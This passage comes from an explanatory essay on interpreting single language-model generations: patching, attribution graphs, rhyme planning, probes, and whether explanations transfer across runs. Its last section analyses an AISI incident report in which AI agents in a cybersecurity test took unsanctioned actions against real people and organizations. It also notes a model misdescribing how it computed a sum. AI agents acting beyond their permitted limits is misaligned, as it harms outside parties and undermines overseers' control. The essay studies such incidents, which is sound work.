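3. Run it on the second prefix, but overwrite one activation, at a chosen layer and position, with the recorded one.
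4. Let the rest of the forward pass proceed and see how far the output has moved toward that of the first prefix.
5. Repeat this for other layers, positions or components.

In the 2024 run, the logit of Charles is 2.94 higher than that of Elizabeth. In the 2021 run, it is 2.20 lower. Suppose that copying the output of one attention head from the 2024 run into the 2021 run raises the difference from −2.20 to 1.40, which closes 70 percent of the gap between the runs. The probability of Charles then rises from 0.10 to 0.80, which is 83 percent of the way to its 2024 value of 0.95. Both percentages are correct, so anyone who claims that a component accounts for some share of a behaviour needs to say which quantity they measured.

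Patching detects only what differs between the two prefixes. The network must also recognize that the question is about a British head of state, but it does so in both runs, so swapping the responsible components changes nothing. One failed patch is also weak evidence. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes copying hidden states from a written chain of thought into a run in which the model answers directly. On average, 17 percent of the states recovered the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B, so a researcher who tried only one or two would probably have found none that worked.

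To find a circuit, researchers run tests like these on many components and connections and keep the ones that matter. They then replace everything else, for example with activations from the contrasting prompt, and check whether the remaining components reproduce the original output. The circuit explains the chosen quantity on the chosen prompts, and another sample of prompts may give a somewhat different circuit.

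### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph needs no contrasting prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the AI company Anthropic. Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers first trained a more readable substitute for the MLP layers. It has 30 million features, each active on only a few texts and many of them easy to label, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". For each prompt, they then proceeded as follows:

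1. Run the original model, copy its attention patterns, and add correction terms wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's.
2. Start from one output token and trace back which features raised or lowered its score, which earlier features activated those, and so on to the words of the prompt.
3. Remove the weak connections and group related features by hand.
4. Suppress or boost the groups in the original model to check that its output changes as the graph predicts.

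For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph led from Dallas to Texas and from Texas, together with "capital", to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model wrote Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step and hadn't only memorized the answer, although the graph also contained a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

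Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they describe are successes. A graph also treats the attention patterns as fixed, so it can show what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to those positions. In their analysis of how the model finds the opposite of "small", a crucial step seems to work by changing where heads attend, which the graph can't show.

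### The year and the name

Suppose researchers trace the 0.41 difference between the logits of the two years to two groups of features. Features that respond to the word "current" raise the logit of 2024 relative to that of 2021 by 1.20, and features that reflect how often each year appears in training text lower it by 0.79. This would be a satisfying explanation of the probabilities. We could test it by removing the "current" features, which should change the difference to −0.79 and lower the probability of 2024 from 0.60 to 0.31.

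But this analysis doesn't explain why a particular run wrote 2021. Someone who starts from the 2021 transcript will naturally trace back from the logit of 2021 and list everything that supported that year. The list correctly explains why 2021 had a probability of 0.4, but it would have been the same if the run had sampled 2024. On Railton's account, the analysis supplies the mechanism behind the probability, and we still have to add that the run did write 2021.

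One step later, a graph for Elizabeth would lead back to the words "head of state" and to 2021. It would explain the probability of 0.90, but the year would be part of its input, like the question. The graph would therefore leave out the sampling of the year, which affected the answer more than any other draw.

Analyzing a single forward pass also can't explain why 39 percent of runs name Elizabeth. To explain that, researchers can change features and then sample whole texts. If suppressing the "current" features affects only the year, the probability of Elizabeth should rise from 0.39 to 0.63. A long chain of thought has too many steps to analyze each one, but Forking Paths Analysis can suggest which few are worth examining.

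### Rhymes chosen in advance

Analyzing a forward pass can sometimes explain words that come much later. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and under greedy decoding it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The researchers had expected the network to find a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

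The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features and activated one for "green" taken from another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the choice of "like", and suppressing them made the model write a transition that suited "habit" instead. In 25 randomly chosen poems, activating "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70 percent of the time.

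These interventions are strong evidence that this model sometimes settles on candidate rhymes early and that the candidates shape the words before them. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always do this, or the researchers may have missed some cases because their 30 million features don't capture everything in the model.

The result has been hard to reproduce in small models. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering features changed the probability of the rhyme, but almost always at the last token before the rhyme word and never at the line break. When Jacopin steered one of the models at the line break and let it write the whole line, the model put the injected word at the beginning of the line in 703 of 720 samples and did not change the rhyme.

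Jacopin's features directly promote a word, so they might miss a plan stored in another form. Jacopin's patching test avoids this problem by copying the complete hidden state at the line break, at every layer, from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. This is convincing evidence that the line break plays little part in choosing the rhyme in these small models. Jacopin treats the result as a limit on the original finding, not a refutation.

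Larger open models look more like Claude. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can predict the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break, but in the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families the effect is clear only in the largest model. The classifiers may partly be detecting the sound of the line that just ended, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller models process the same line.

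*What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which a representation of the rhyme appears at the end of the first line, from backward planning, in which the words of the second line prepare for the rhyme. The paper reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so researchers disagree about how large a model has to be to plan.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that models can carry information about a line's last word in advance (forward planning) without doing much to write toward it (backward planning). Steering changed the rhyme in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. To test whether the earlier words had adapted to the new rhyme, the researchers compared the steered line with the original. The steered line was no better at helping the model reach the new rhyme. When they kept the steered line but stopped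 steering, the models still produced the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time. The evidence that Claude does write toward a planned last word comes from a much smaller number of detailed cases.

### Fixed, decodable and used

At the line break, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active, although only "rabbit" appeared in the poem. Perhaps hidden states generally represent texts that a model could have written but didn't. Evidence for a weaker claim is easy to mistake for evidence of this one.

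The weakest claim is that **the prefix fixes the outcome distribution**, given the weights, sampling settings and numerical conditions. This is true of every language model, even one that represents nothing about the future. In the monarch example, the probability of Elizabeth is 0.39 before the year is sampled, but the network doesn't have to compute that number anywhere. It computes 0.6 and 0.4 for the years, and the name's probabilities come from a later forward pass.

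A stronger claim is that the outcome distribution can be decoded from the hidden states. Researchers test this with a probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from a hidden state. A powerful enough probe could pass this test trivially by recovering the prefix and resampling from its own copy of the language model. Success is therefore informative only if the probe is simple and outperforms a predictor that sees only the text.

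The strongest claim is that the model uses this information. To show this, researchers have to change it inside the network and observe that the output changes to match. The experiments on "rabbit" and "like" did this for one poem.

### Reading the outcome distribution from hidden states

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used Forking Paths Analysis to estimate the outcome distribution at each token of ten answers by Llama-3.2 3B to multiple-choice math problems. They then trained linear probes to predict those distributions from the model's hidden states. They also trained probes on the hidden states of a different model, Gemma-2 2B, as it read the same text, to find out how much the text alone reveals about the distributions.

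Zur and colleagues measured an error (KL divergence) of 0.11 with Llama's own hidden states and 0.19 with Gemma's, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. Gemma had only read the text, so the text alone was enough for about nine tenths of the improvement that Llama's hidden states gave over that baseline. They argue that the rest reflects information about Llama's decisions that the text doesn't contain.

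That is plausible, but Llama is also the larger model and might have given better predictions about any text. Using both models' hidden states to predict Gemma's answers would separate the two explanations. The test positions also came from the same ten responses as the training positions. Neighbouring tokens usually have nearly the same outcome distribution, so the errors are probably smaller than they would be on new problems.

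These probes predict a distribution over answers, which mostly concerns the answer the model is likely to give. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked specifically for unused alternatives in *Internal Planning in Language Models*. They trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. Each graph had two correct paths from start to goal and a decoy path, and the paths shared no intermediate points. Using only graphs the model solved, they tested whether its hidden states before the answer contained more information about the correct path it didn't write than about the decoy.

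They compressed the hidden states into a small set of codes A and each path into a set of codes B. They then estimated the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

With ordinary training, the hidden states contained 7.60 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy when paths were four points long, and 1.45 times as much when paths were six points long. For a model trained to predict several tokens at once, the ratios were 6.29 and 1.82, respectively.

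This shows that, on average, information about an unused answer was present, but not that the model was choosing between two options. The prompt lists every connection in the graph, and a model that worked back from the goal would pass through both correct paths. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found some sign of this, since on short paths the hidden states had more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. The information about the unused path could be left over from such a search.

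In *Before the Choice*, a November 2026 preprint, Sion tried to rule out explanations like that. The model, Gemma-4-31B, read a description of a small graph and answered A or B, depending on which first move led to the better reward. A probe used the hidden state just before the answer to identify a point on the branch that the model was about to reject. It had to pick the right point from six candidates for each of two versions of the graph.

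Sion preregistered the analysis, and the result was negative. The probe succeeded on 2.0 percent of 293 pairs, close to the 2.8 percent expected from random guessing. A simple predictor that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no hidden states, succeeded on 19.5 percent.

Further checks showed that the probe was partly to blame, since it couldn't reliably identify even points named in the prompt. A better probe succeeded on about 69 percent of pairs in exploratory tests. But only two points were possible at that stage of the graph, one on each branch, so identifying the chosen point was enough to infer the other. A control that inferred the other point this way succeeded on 82 percent of pairs. The monarch example has the same problem. If a probe can read the probability of Charles from a hidden state, it can also read the probability of Elizabeth, because the two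 add to one.

Sion's final design used pairs of graphs that differed only in how the rejected branch continued. The probe identified the right continuation 52.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing (p = 0.18). It identified the chosen branch's continuation 75.6 percent of the time, so it could detect at least some information of this kind. When the differing rules came earlier in the prompt, accuracy on the rejected branch rose to 70.3 percent, but then the representations of the candidate labels could also carry the information.

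The two studies don't contradict each other. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues summarized the hidden states at every position of the prompt in models trained only on this task. Sion asked whether a general-purpose model had gathered the information at the last position before its answer. Sion also warns that failing to decode something with one probe doesn't show that it is absent.

Researchers have had more success predicting the actions a model will take. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to predict the actions of GPT-OSS-20B. The best probe predicted the next action 66 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. For sequences of seven actions, the best accuracy was 3.8 percent. Much of that drop is expected, because a predictor that independently got each action right 66 percent of the time would get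 all seven right only about 6 percent of the time.

### Changing the hidden states

Besides decoding, Zur and colleagues steered Llama toward particular answers. They averaged the hidden states for 500 generations that gave the chosen answer, subtracted the average for 500 generations that gave other answers, and added the difference to the model's hidden states from some token onward. They measured success as the share of ten steered continuations that gave the chosen answer, minus that answer's probability without steering.

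In one problem, selling a book for 27.50 would make a 10 percent profit, but it sells for 25.75, so the correct answer is a profit of 3 percent. When the model wrote that it would now calculate the "loss", the outcome distribution shifted sharply toward a loss of 3 percent. Steering toward the correct answer worked fairly well before that word and hardly at all after it. Across the tokens of this response, the log of steering success and the log of the answer's original probability had a correlation of 0.57. This figure comes from one answer to one of the four examples the researchers studied.

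Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best while the model has other paths available. This finding is useful in practice, but we would expect such a correlation even if the model represented no alternatives. Suppose steering always multiplies an answer's odds by the same factor, k. An answer with a small probability p then rises to about kp. Steering success, measured as this increase, is about (k − 1)p, which is proportional to the original probability, so the two would lie on a straight line on logarithmic scales.

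A better test needs a case where we know the whole distribution of future texts. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, a paper from September 2026, used sequences of letters from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a simple random process with a few hidden states. At each step, it emits a letter and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current one. An observer sees only the letters but can calculate the probability of each hidden state. These probabilities, η, are called the belief state, and they determine the probability of every possible continuation:

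P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = η T(x₁) T(x₂) … T(xₙ) **1**

Here T(x) is a table of the probabilities of emitting letter x and moving from one state to another, and multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the results.

The belief state can contain more than the next-token probabilities. Suppose the model in the monarch example always begins its answer with "The year is". The next token is then "The" with or without the newspaper sentence in the prompt, but adding that sentence changes the probability of 2024 several tokens later. A network that tracked only the next token wouldn't need to distinguish the two prompts yet.

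Balcells and colleagues gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 such processes. Linear probes could read the belief state from the models' hidden states, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 for each combination, where 1 is perfect. For most of the processes, the probes recovered the belief state better than they could have from the next-token probabilities alone. The researchers then shifted the hidden states at the last few positions toward a different belief state, and the models' next-letter predictions shifted to match. Substituting a random belief state didn't produce the target's predictions.

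This is the best evidence so far that models use a representation related to the whole distribution of continuations, but changing the belief state usually changes the next-token probabilities too, and those might account for the effect on the output. The researchers also changed the belief state without changing the next-token probabilities. Later layers preserved the change, but the researchers couldn't establish whether it influenced anything beyond the current token. The processes are also much simpler than text, and Balcells and colleagues chose ones that the models could predict well.

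### Whether hidden states or written text should be the object of study

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) argues that researchers should by default study reasoning by looking at how hidden states develop, and should treat the written chain of thought as only a partial view of it. The paper compares three hypotheses about where reasoning mainly takes place: in hidden states, in the meaning of the written text, or in neither, because only the amount of computation the model performs matters.

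Wang's case for hidden states has three parts. Written reasoning often leaves out what influenced the answer. Probes can sometimes tell from hidden states whether an answer will be correct before the model writes the relevant reasoning. Steering a few internal features can improve reasoning without any written chain of thought. Wang admits that many of the experiments also changed the amount of computation, and presents the conclusion as a working assumption that may be wrong for some tasks.

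Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum along one path and finding its last digit along another. When they asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. Its written account would have misled anyone who wanted to know how the network did the sum.

An ordinary language model could discard its hidden states after every token and recompute them from the text, with no effect on its output apart from rounding. Two runs with the same text so far therefore have the same hidden states, and they diverge only when the decoder draws different tokens. In the monarch example, the hidden states explain the probabilities of the two years, but a run that wrote 2021 and one that wrote 2024 first differed in the token the decoder drew.

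The reply also meets much of Wang's standard for showing that written text matters. Wang wants experiments that change the meaning of an intermediate step while keeping the amount of computation the same. Replacing 2024 with 2021 does this because each year is one token, so the number of forward passes before the name doesn't change. The replacement raises the probability of Elizabeth from 0.05 to 0.90. These probabilities are invented, but resampling studies have found large effects from changing a sentence in real chains of thought. Those studies didn't control the length of what followed the changed sentence.

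Wang could answer that a word can affect later steps through something other than the meaning a reader sees in it. The paper cites experiments in which meaningless filler tokens gave models much of the benefit of written reasoning on some tasks. These results are a good reason not to treat a chain of thought as the model's own explanation of its answer, but they don't justify leaving the text out of the analysis, because the sampled tokens still determine which hidden states come next.

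The reply applies only to models that pass nothing but tokens from one step to the next. Wang also discusses systems that reason by feeding a hidden state back into the network instead of a sampled token. In such a system, two runs could produce the same text and still be in different hidden states, so researchers would need a record of those states to tell the runs apart.

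## When an explanation of one generation holds for others

People usually want to learn something about other generations from the explanation of one. If a model wrongly named Elizabeth because it had written 2021, its operator will want to know whether putting the current date in the prompt would prevent the same mistake in later generations.

We can test this. An explanation of one generation transfers if it correctly predicts what the same change would do to fresh generations. For the run that wrote 2021 and then Elizabeth, the test goes as follows:

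1. Turn the explanation into a prediction about a change. Here, replacing 2021 with 2024 should lower the probability of Elizabeth from 0.90 to 0.05.
2. Sample new generations from the same prompt and settings, and find the ones to which the prediction applies, which are those that contain 2021.
3. Make the change in each of them at the matching place, let the model continue many times, and do the same without the change.
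4. Compare the effect in each generation with the prediction, and record what share of the generations it applied to.

In the example, the prediction applies to 40 percent of runs and is right in all of them. Someone deciding on a fix needs both facts. If the model wrote 2021 in only 1 percent of runs, the explanation would be just as accurate, but making the model always write 2024 would hardly matter.

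Continuing the original generation many times from the same prefix doesn't test whether an explanation transfers. The probabilities depend only on the prefix, so the continuations all come from one distribution, and adding more only reduces the sampling error. The monarch example is unusually easy because every run that writes 2021 has the same prefix. Two real chains of thought hardly ever reach a step through the same words, so we have to test whether the step has the same effect after different text.

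### Why an explanation may not transfer

One reason is that the model may reach the same answer in different ways. In the problem about the binary digits of 66666, the model corrected itself in one run by converting the number to decimal. In another run, it could get the right answer by noticing the leading zero. Preventing the conversion might ruin the first run but wouldn't affect the second. Similarly, 3 of the 39 percentage points for Elizabeth come from runs in which the model wrote 2024. An explanation based on one of those runs would cover only one in thirteen Elizabeth answers.

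Fresh runs may also take a different branch at a fork. When Bigelow and colleagues asked a model about an actress, its greedy response made a false claim about Mia Sara. An explanation of that claim could be entirely correct, but it wouldn't apply to responses about Robin Tunney, the most common answer in fresh runs, because they don't make the claim. An explanation of the fork at "Mia" applies more widely because it covers the responses on both branches.

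A third problem is that people tend to study transcripts that seem odd to them. Someone who reads a hundred monarch runs and picks the most puzzling will probably choose one of the seven or so in which the name doesn't fit the year. "The model ignores the year it has just written" is a fair description of that run but is wrong about the roughly 93 runs in which the name fits.

Picking out the most striking result within a transcript causes a similar error. Suppose an outcome has probability one half, and researchers test 100 sentences that have no effect on it, using 100 rollouts with each sentence and 100 without it. The largest of the 100 measured effects will typically be nearly 20 percentage points by chance. That effect would shrink to about zero on fresh generations. The researchers can avoid this error by choosing the sentence with one set of rollouts and measuring its effect with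 another. That doesn't make the transcript any more typical, so they should also pick some transcripts at random.

### Effects that cancel out

An internal component can also play different roles in different branches. Suppose researchers disable one component of the network after the model has written the year, and get these results:

| Year written | Share of runs | Charles, component intact | Charles, component disabled | Change |
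|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.65 | −0.30 |
| 2021 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.55 | +0.45 |
| All runs | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |

A researcher who studied only a run with 2024 would conclude that the component makes the model answer Charles, while one who studied only a run with 2021 would conclude that it makes the model answer Elizabeth. Each would be right about the branch they studied but wrong about the direction of the effect in the other. A third researcher, who compared only the overall rates, would conclude that the component does nothing, because the two effects cancel (0.6 × 0.30 and 0.4 × 0.45 are both 0.18).

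The component matters a great deal. Whatever sampler the decoder uses, disabling the component must change the answer in at least 30 percent of the runs that wrote 2024 and at least 45 percent of those that wrote 2021, which amounts to at least 36 percent of all runs.

In both branches, the component helps make the name fit the year. Disabling it shifts the logit difference between the names by almost the same amount in each, 2.3 toward Elizabeth after 2024 and 2.4 toward Charles after 2021. We can also see the effect in the overall figures if we change the outcome map to sort runs by whether the name fits the year, instead of by the name. The probability that the name fits is then 0.93 with the component and 0.57 without it.

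Exact cancellation like this would be a coincidence, but partial cancellation is probably common. A component's average effect weights its effect in each branch by how often that branch occurs, so the average can change even if the component's role stays the same. If another wording of the question made the model write 2024 in 90 percent of runs, and nothing else changed, disabling the component would lower the overall rate of Charles from 0.87 to 0.64. Researchers who used different wordings could disagree about whether the component matters at all, even though they were studying the same mechanism.

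### How circuits vary with the data

Researchers who look for circuits often patch each connection in turn, average its effect over many prompts, and keep the connections with the largest average effects. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) tested how stable the results are in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with about a billion parameters each. The models had three tasks: naming the person who receives something, making a verb agree with its subject, and giving a later year than the one in the prompt.

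When the effects of connections in GPT-2 small were calculated exactly for each prompt, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. If the effects roughly follow a normal distribution, only about 2 percent of prompts would show an effect in the opposite direction. This is good evidence that the size of an effect depends on the prompt, but it doesn't suggest that reversals like the one in the monarch example are common. With the faster approximations that researchers use on larger models, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, though some of that spread is approximation error.

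Méloux and colleagues then repeated the whole search 100 times with bootstrap samples, which are new sets of prompts drawn at random from the original set, with repeats allowed. They compared two circuits by dividing the number of connections found in both by the number found in at least one. This measure, the Jaccard index, averaged 0.56, which means that two circuits of 20 connections would have about 14 in common. The average was 0.79, or about 18 in common, with newly generated sets of prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts.

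This order is puzzling because a bootstrap sample reuses the original prompts, so we would expect completely new prompts to change the circuit at least as much. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual connections. But a new set of prompts has sampling noise too, so the 0.56 figure may exaggerate how different the circuit would be if another laboratory repeated the study.

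Many of the circuits also reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. On average, circuits from bootstrap samples gave a different output from the full model on 44 percent of prompts. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, the figure was between 69 and 82 percent on two of the three tasks. Such a circuit doesn't explain even the prompts it came from, so its instability is weak evidence of how stable a good circuit would be.

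The choice of search method also mattered. With the data held fixed, some versions of the search produced circuits that had a Jaccard index below 0.1 with the median circuit for the same model and task. Two researchers could therefore publish almost entirely different circuits without either making a mistake. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

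Their study varied the prompts, not the text a model samples after them. It didn't cover open-ended generation, but the same approach would work there. Researchers could sample many generations, cut each one at the step of interest, and measure the component's effect separately for every prefix. In the monarch example, they would find an average effect of zero with a standard deviation of 0.37. A search that kept only the components with the largest average effects would discard this one, even though its standard deviation is a reason to examine it more closely.

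### The same answer by different paths

Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, studied how the outcome distribution changes during a generation. They sampled one response to each question from 16 open-weight models, using three sets of math problems and one of science questions. They cut each response every 16 tokens and had the model continue 16 times from each cut.

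They then classified the responses by whether the correct answer was the most probable one at the start, along the way and at the end of the reasoning. There are eight categories, four for right answers and four for wrong ones. If Charles is correct and we treat the year as the reasoning, the four possible texts in the monarch example fall into four different categories:

| Text | Probability of Charles before and after the year | Category | Share of runs |
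|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Charles | 0.61, then 0.95 | Stable success | 57% |
| 2021, Charles | 0.61, then 0.10 | Fragile success | 4% |
| 2021, Elizabeth | 0.61, then 0.10 | Escape | 36% |
| 2024, Elizabeth | 0.61, then 0.95 | Stochastic miss | 3% |

The first two texts contain the same correct answer, Charles, but need different explanations. The year made Charles very likely in the first text and unlikely in the second, where the model produced it anyway. Switching to the other year would lower the probability of Charles in the first text and raise it in the second, so an explanation of either text fails the transfer test on the other.

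In the study, models with similar accuracy could have quite different mixtures of these categories. Responses could also have similar entropy throughout but different leading answers. For example, a model that gives Charles a probability of 0.9 and Elizabeth 0.1 has the same entropy as one that gives Charles 0.1 and Elizabeth 0.9. The comparison paired responses from different models to the same question, so it shows that entropy leaves out important information, but it doesn't measure how much one model's responses differ from each other.

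Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also calculated seven measures for each response, such as how often the leading answer changed and how early one answer reached a probability of 0.8 and stayed there. For every measure, differences between individual responses by the same model on the same set of questions were the largest source of variance, accounting for between about half and nearly nine tenths of the total. They conclude that a model doesn't have one characteristic way of reasoning on a given task.

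That conclusion is probably right, but we can't infer from it how well an explanation of one run holds for another run on the same question. With only one response per question, the variation between responses includes the variation between questions, and a model settles on an answer sooner when the question is easy. Separating the two would require several responses to each question.

Some of the variation is also sampling error. If two answers are equally likely throughout a response, estimates from only 16 continuations will often make the leading answer appear to switch.

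The paths also depended on training and temperature. Instruction-tuned models generally went through fewer answers and settled on one earlier than their base models. In a test of four models, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 made them go through more answers and settle later. An explanation of when a model settled on its answer may therefore be wrong for the same model at another temperature.

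Some patterns hold across many responses. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) summarizes each response by how the model's uncertainty changes as it generates the text. Across five models, uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in correct responses than in incorrect ones. Given one correct and one incorrect response, the best predictor based on these changes ranked the correct one higher about 81 percent of the time. It did almost as well using only the first few hundred tokens.

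The link between a steep fall in uncertainty and a correct answer is useful for catching errors early, but it isn't yet an explanation that could pass or fail the transfer test, because it doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the response. Easy problems might cause both the steep fall and the correct answer. In that case, making a model commit to an answer sooner would not make its answers correct more often.

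### Sentences with similar effects in many chains

The résumé study by Macar and colleagues is a better example of an explanation that holds for other generations. They generated 500 chains of thought for each of four candidate names on each of eight résumés, 16,000 in all, and had Qwen3-8B continue only once from each sentence. The blackmail study instead sampled many continuations from a few chains.

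For each résumé, they sorted the sentences into 32 clusters by meaning. The effect of a cluster C is the average change in the probability of a yes when the model writes one of its sentences:

Effect(C) = average over sentences s in C of [P(yes | text up to and including s) − P(yes | text before s)]

One continuation is far too few to measure the effect of a single sentence, but averaging over hundreds or thousands of similar sentences largely cancels out the errors.

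Sentences such as "But the question is whether to interview" gave the clearest result. They raised the probability of a yes for all eight résumés, by between 1.2 and 7.5 percentage points, and their cluster was among the five most favourable every time. Random noise would almost never produce that. Macar and colleagues suggest that the model applies a lower standard after such a sentence because the sentence restates that the decision is only about an interview, not about hiring. Whatever the reason, someone who found this effect in the chains for one résumé could have correctly predicted its direction for the other seven.

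Most of the other effects are less consistent. Macar and colleagues say that calling the candidate overqualified was among the strongest influences against a yes. But in their detailed results, "So maybe he's overqualified" is among the five most favourable clusters for four résumés, with effects of 1.0 to 1.3 points. "The job is for a mid-level IT role" lowered the probability of a yes for two résumés and raised it for another.

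These reversals may be mostly noise. The phrase "Okay, let's see" has measured effects of −1.6, −1.2 and +2.0 points on three résumés, though it probably doesn't affect the decision. With one continuation before and one after each sentence, a cluster of 2,000 sentences has a standard error of up to about 1.6 points, so effects of one or two points are too small to interpret. The 5.9-point drop on one résumé after "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" is more likely to be real.

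Macar and colleagues write that the clusters have similar effects across chains of thought, but they measured only the mean effect. A sentence that raises the probability of a yes by 5 points in every chain would get the same score as one that raises it by 15 points in half the chains and lowers it by 5 in the rest. The monarch example has the same problem. To check for such differences, researchers could divide the chains by what came earlier, such as whether the model had already called the candidate too senior, and estimate the effect separately in each group.

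Large collections of chains can also explain things that no single chain could. Sentences that appeared more often for Black women than for White men tended to favour a yes. The correlation was only 0.25, but it matches the direction of the difference in the decisions. A reader with one transcript couldn't detect this, because the model writes the same kinds of sentences for both candidates and only their frequencies differ.

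Grouping sentences across many generations also helps with the last step of the transfer test, which is finding how often an explanation applies. In the binary-digits problem, researchers could label each sentence as counting digits or converting to decimal, then measure what share of runs use each method and what share switch between them. They would have to read some of the groups to check them, because a program that merges any two similar sentences can put unrelated ideas in the same group through a series of small differences.

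### What an incident report can support

People who investigate AI incidents often have to generalize from a few transcripts. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted outside the limits of the test, against real people and organizations. Its investigators found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives enough detail to separate the results by model:

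| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

One transcript is enough to show that a model can do this under the test conditions. It also gives the order of events and may suggest causes. AISI mentions several, including the difficulty of the task, open internet access, and the lack of any instruction against such actions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits.

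A transcript can't show how much each of these mattered. AISI found that agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt was not necessary for the behaviour. Someone who read only a run with the faulty prompt might blame the prompt for everything. The prompt may still have made the behaviour more likely, but investigators would have to compare the rates with and without it to find out.

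The pooled count of 10 in 122, or 8 percent, describes this set of runs but doesn't estimate the rate for any one model. The rate was 21 percent for Mythos 5 and 3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same test with a larger share of Mythos 5 runs would have produced a higher pooled figure, even if each model's rate had stayed the same.

The figures for each model are uncertain too. If the runs were independent, Mythos 5's 9 cases in 43 would be compatible with a true rate of about 11 to 35 percent. The actual uncertainty is greater, because some agents found and used material that earlier agents had left online, so one unusual run could affect later ones. AISI also says that most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, so they are not 19 separate pieces of evidence about how often a model decides to break the rules.

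Finding no cases in the other five models is weak evidence that they are safer. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model that did this in a quarter of its runs would still have about a 7 or 8 percent chance of showing no cases in nine runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns, in a note about its own tests added six days after publication, that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

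Investigators could also restore one run to the point just before its first unsanctioned action and let the model continue from that prefix many times in a simulated network. This would estimate how likely the action was at that point. If the model took the action in 90 of 100 continuations, something earlier had already made it likely, and they should repeat the test from an earlier point. If it took the action in only 3, the random draws after that point mattered a great deal.

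Neither result would show how often a run reaches that point. If 5 percent of fresh runs reached a similar situation and 90 percent of those then took the action, the action would occur by that route in 4.5 percent of all fresh runs. Measuring the 5 percent figure requires new runs that start at the beginning.

Reruns are also harder for an agent than for a model that only writes text. The prefix includes the earlier replies from websites and tools, but the investigators would have to simulate all the later ones. The model might behave differently if the simulated replies seemed artificial. That could change the result considerably, because AISI says it is still unclear when the agent understood that its actions were real.

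To test a fix, such as an explicit instruction to stay within the test network, investigators would have to start fresh runs with and without it. Each run would need its own isolated copy of the network, so that no agent could find what another had left. If the true rate for Mythos 5 is 21 percent and the instruction cuts it to 10 percent, they would need about 170 runs of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The result would apply only to similar tests, because AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is under other conditions.
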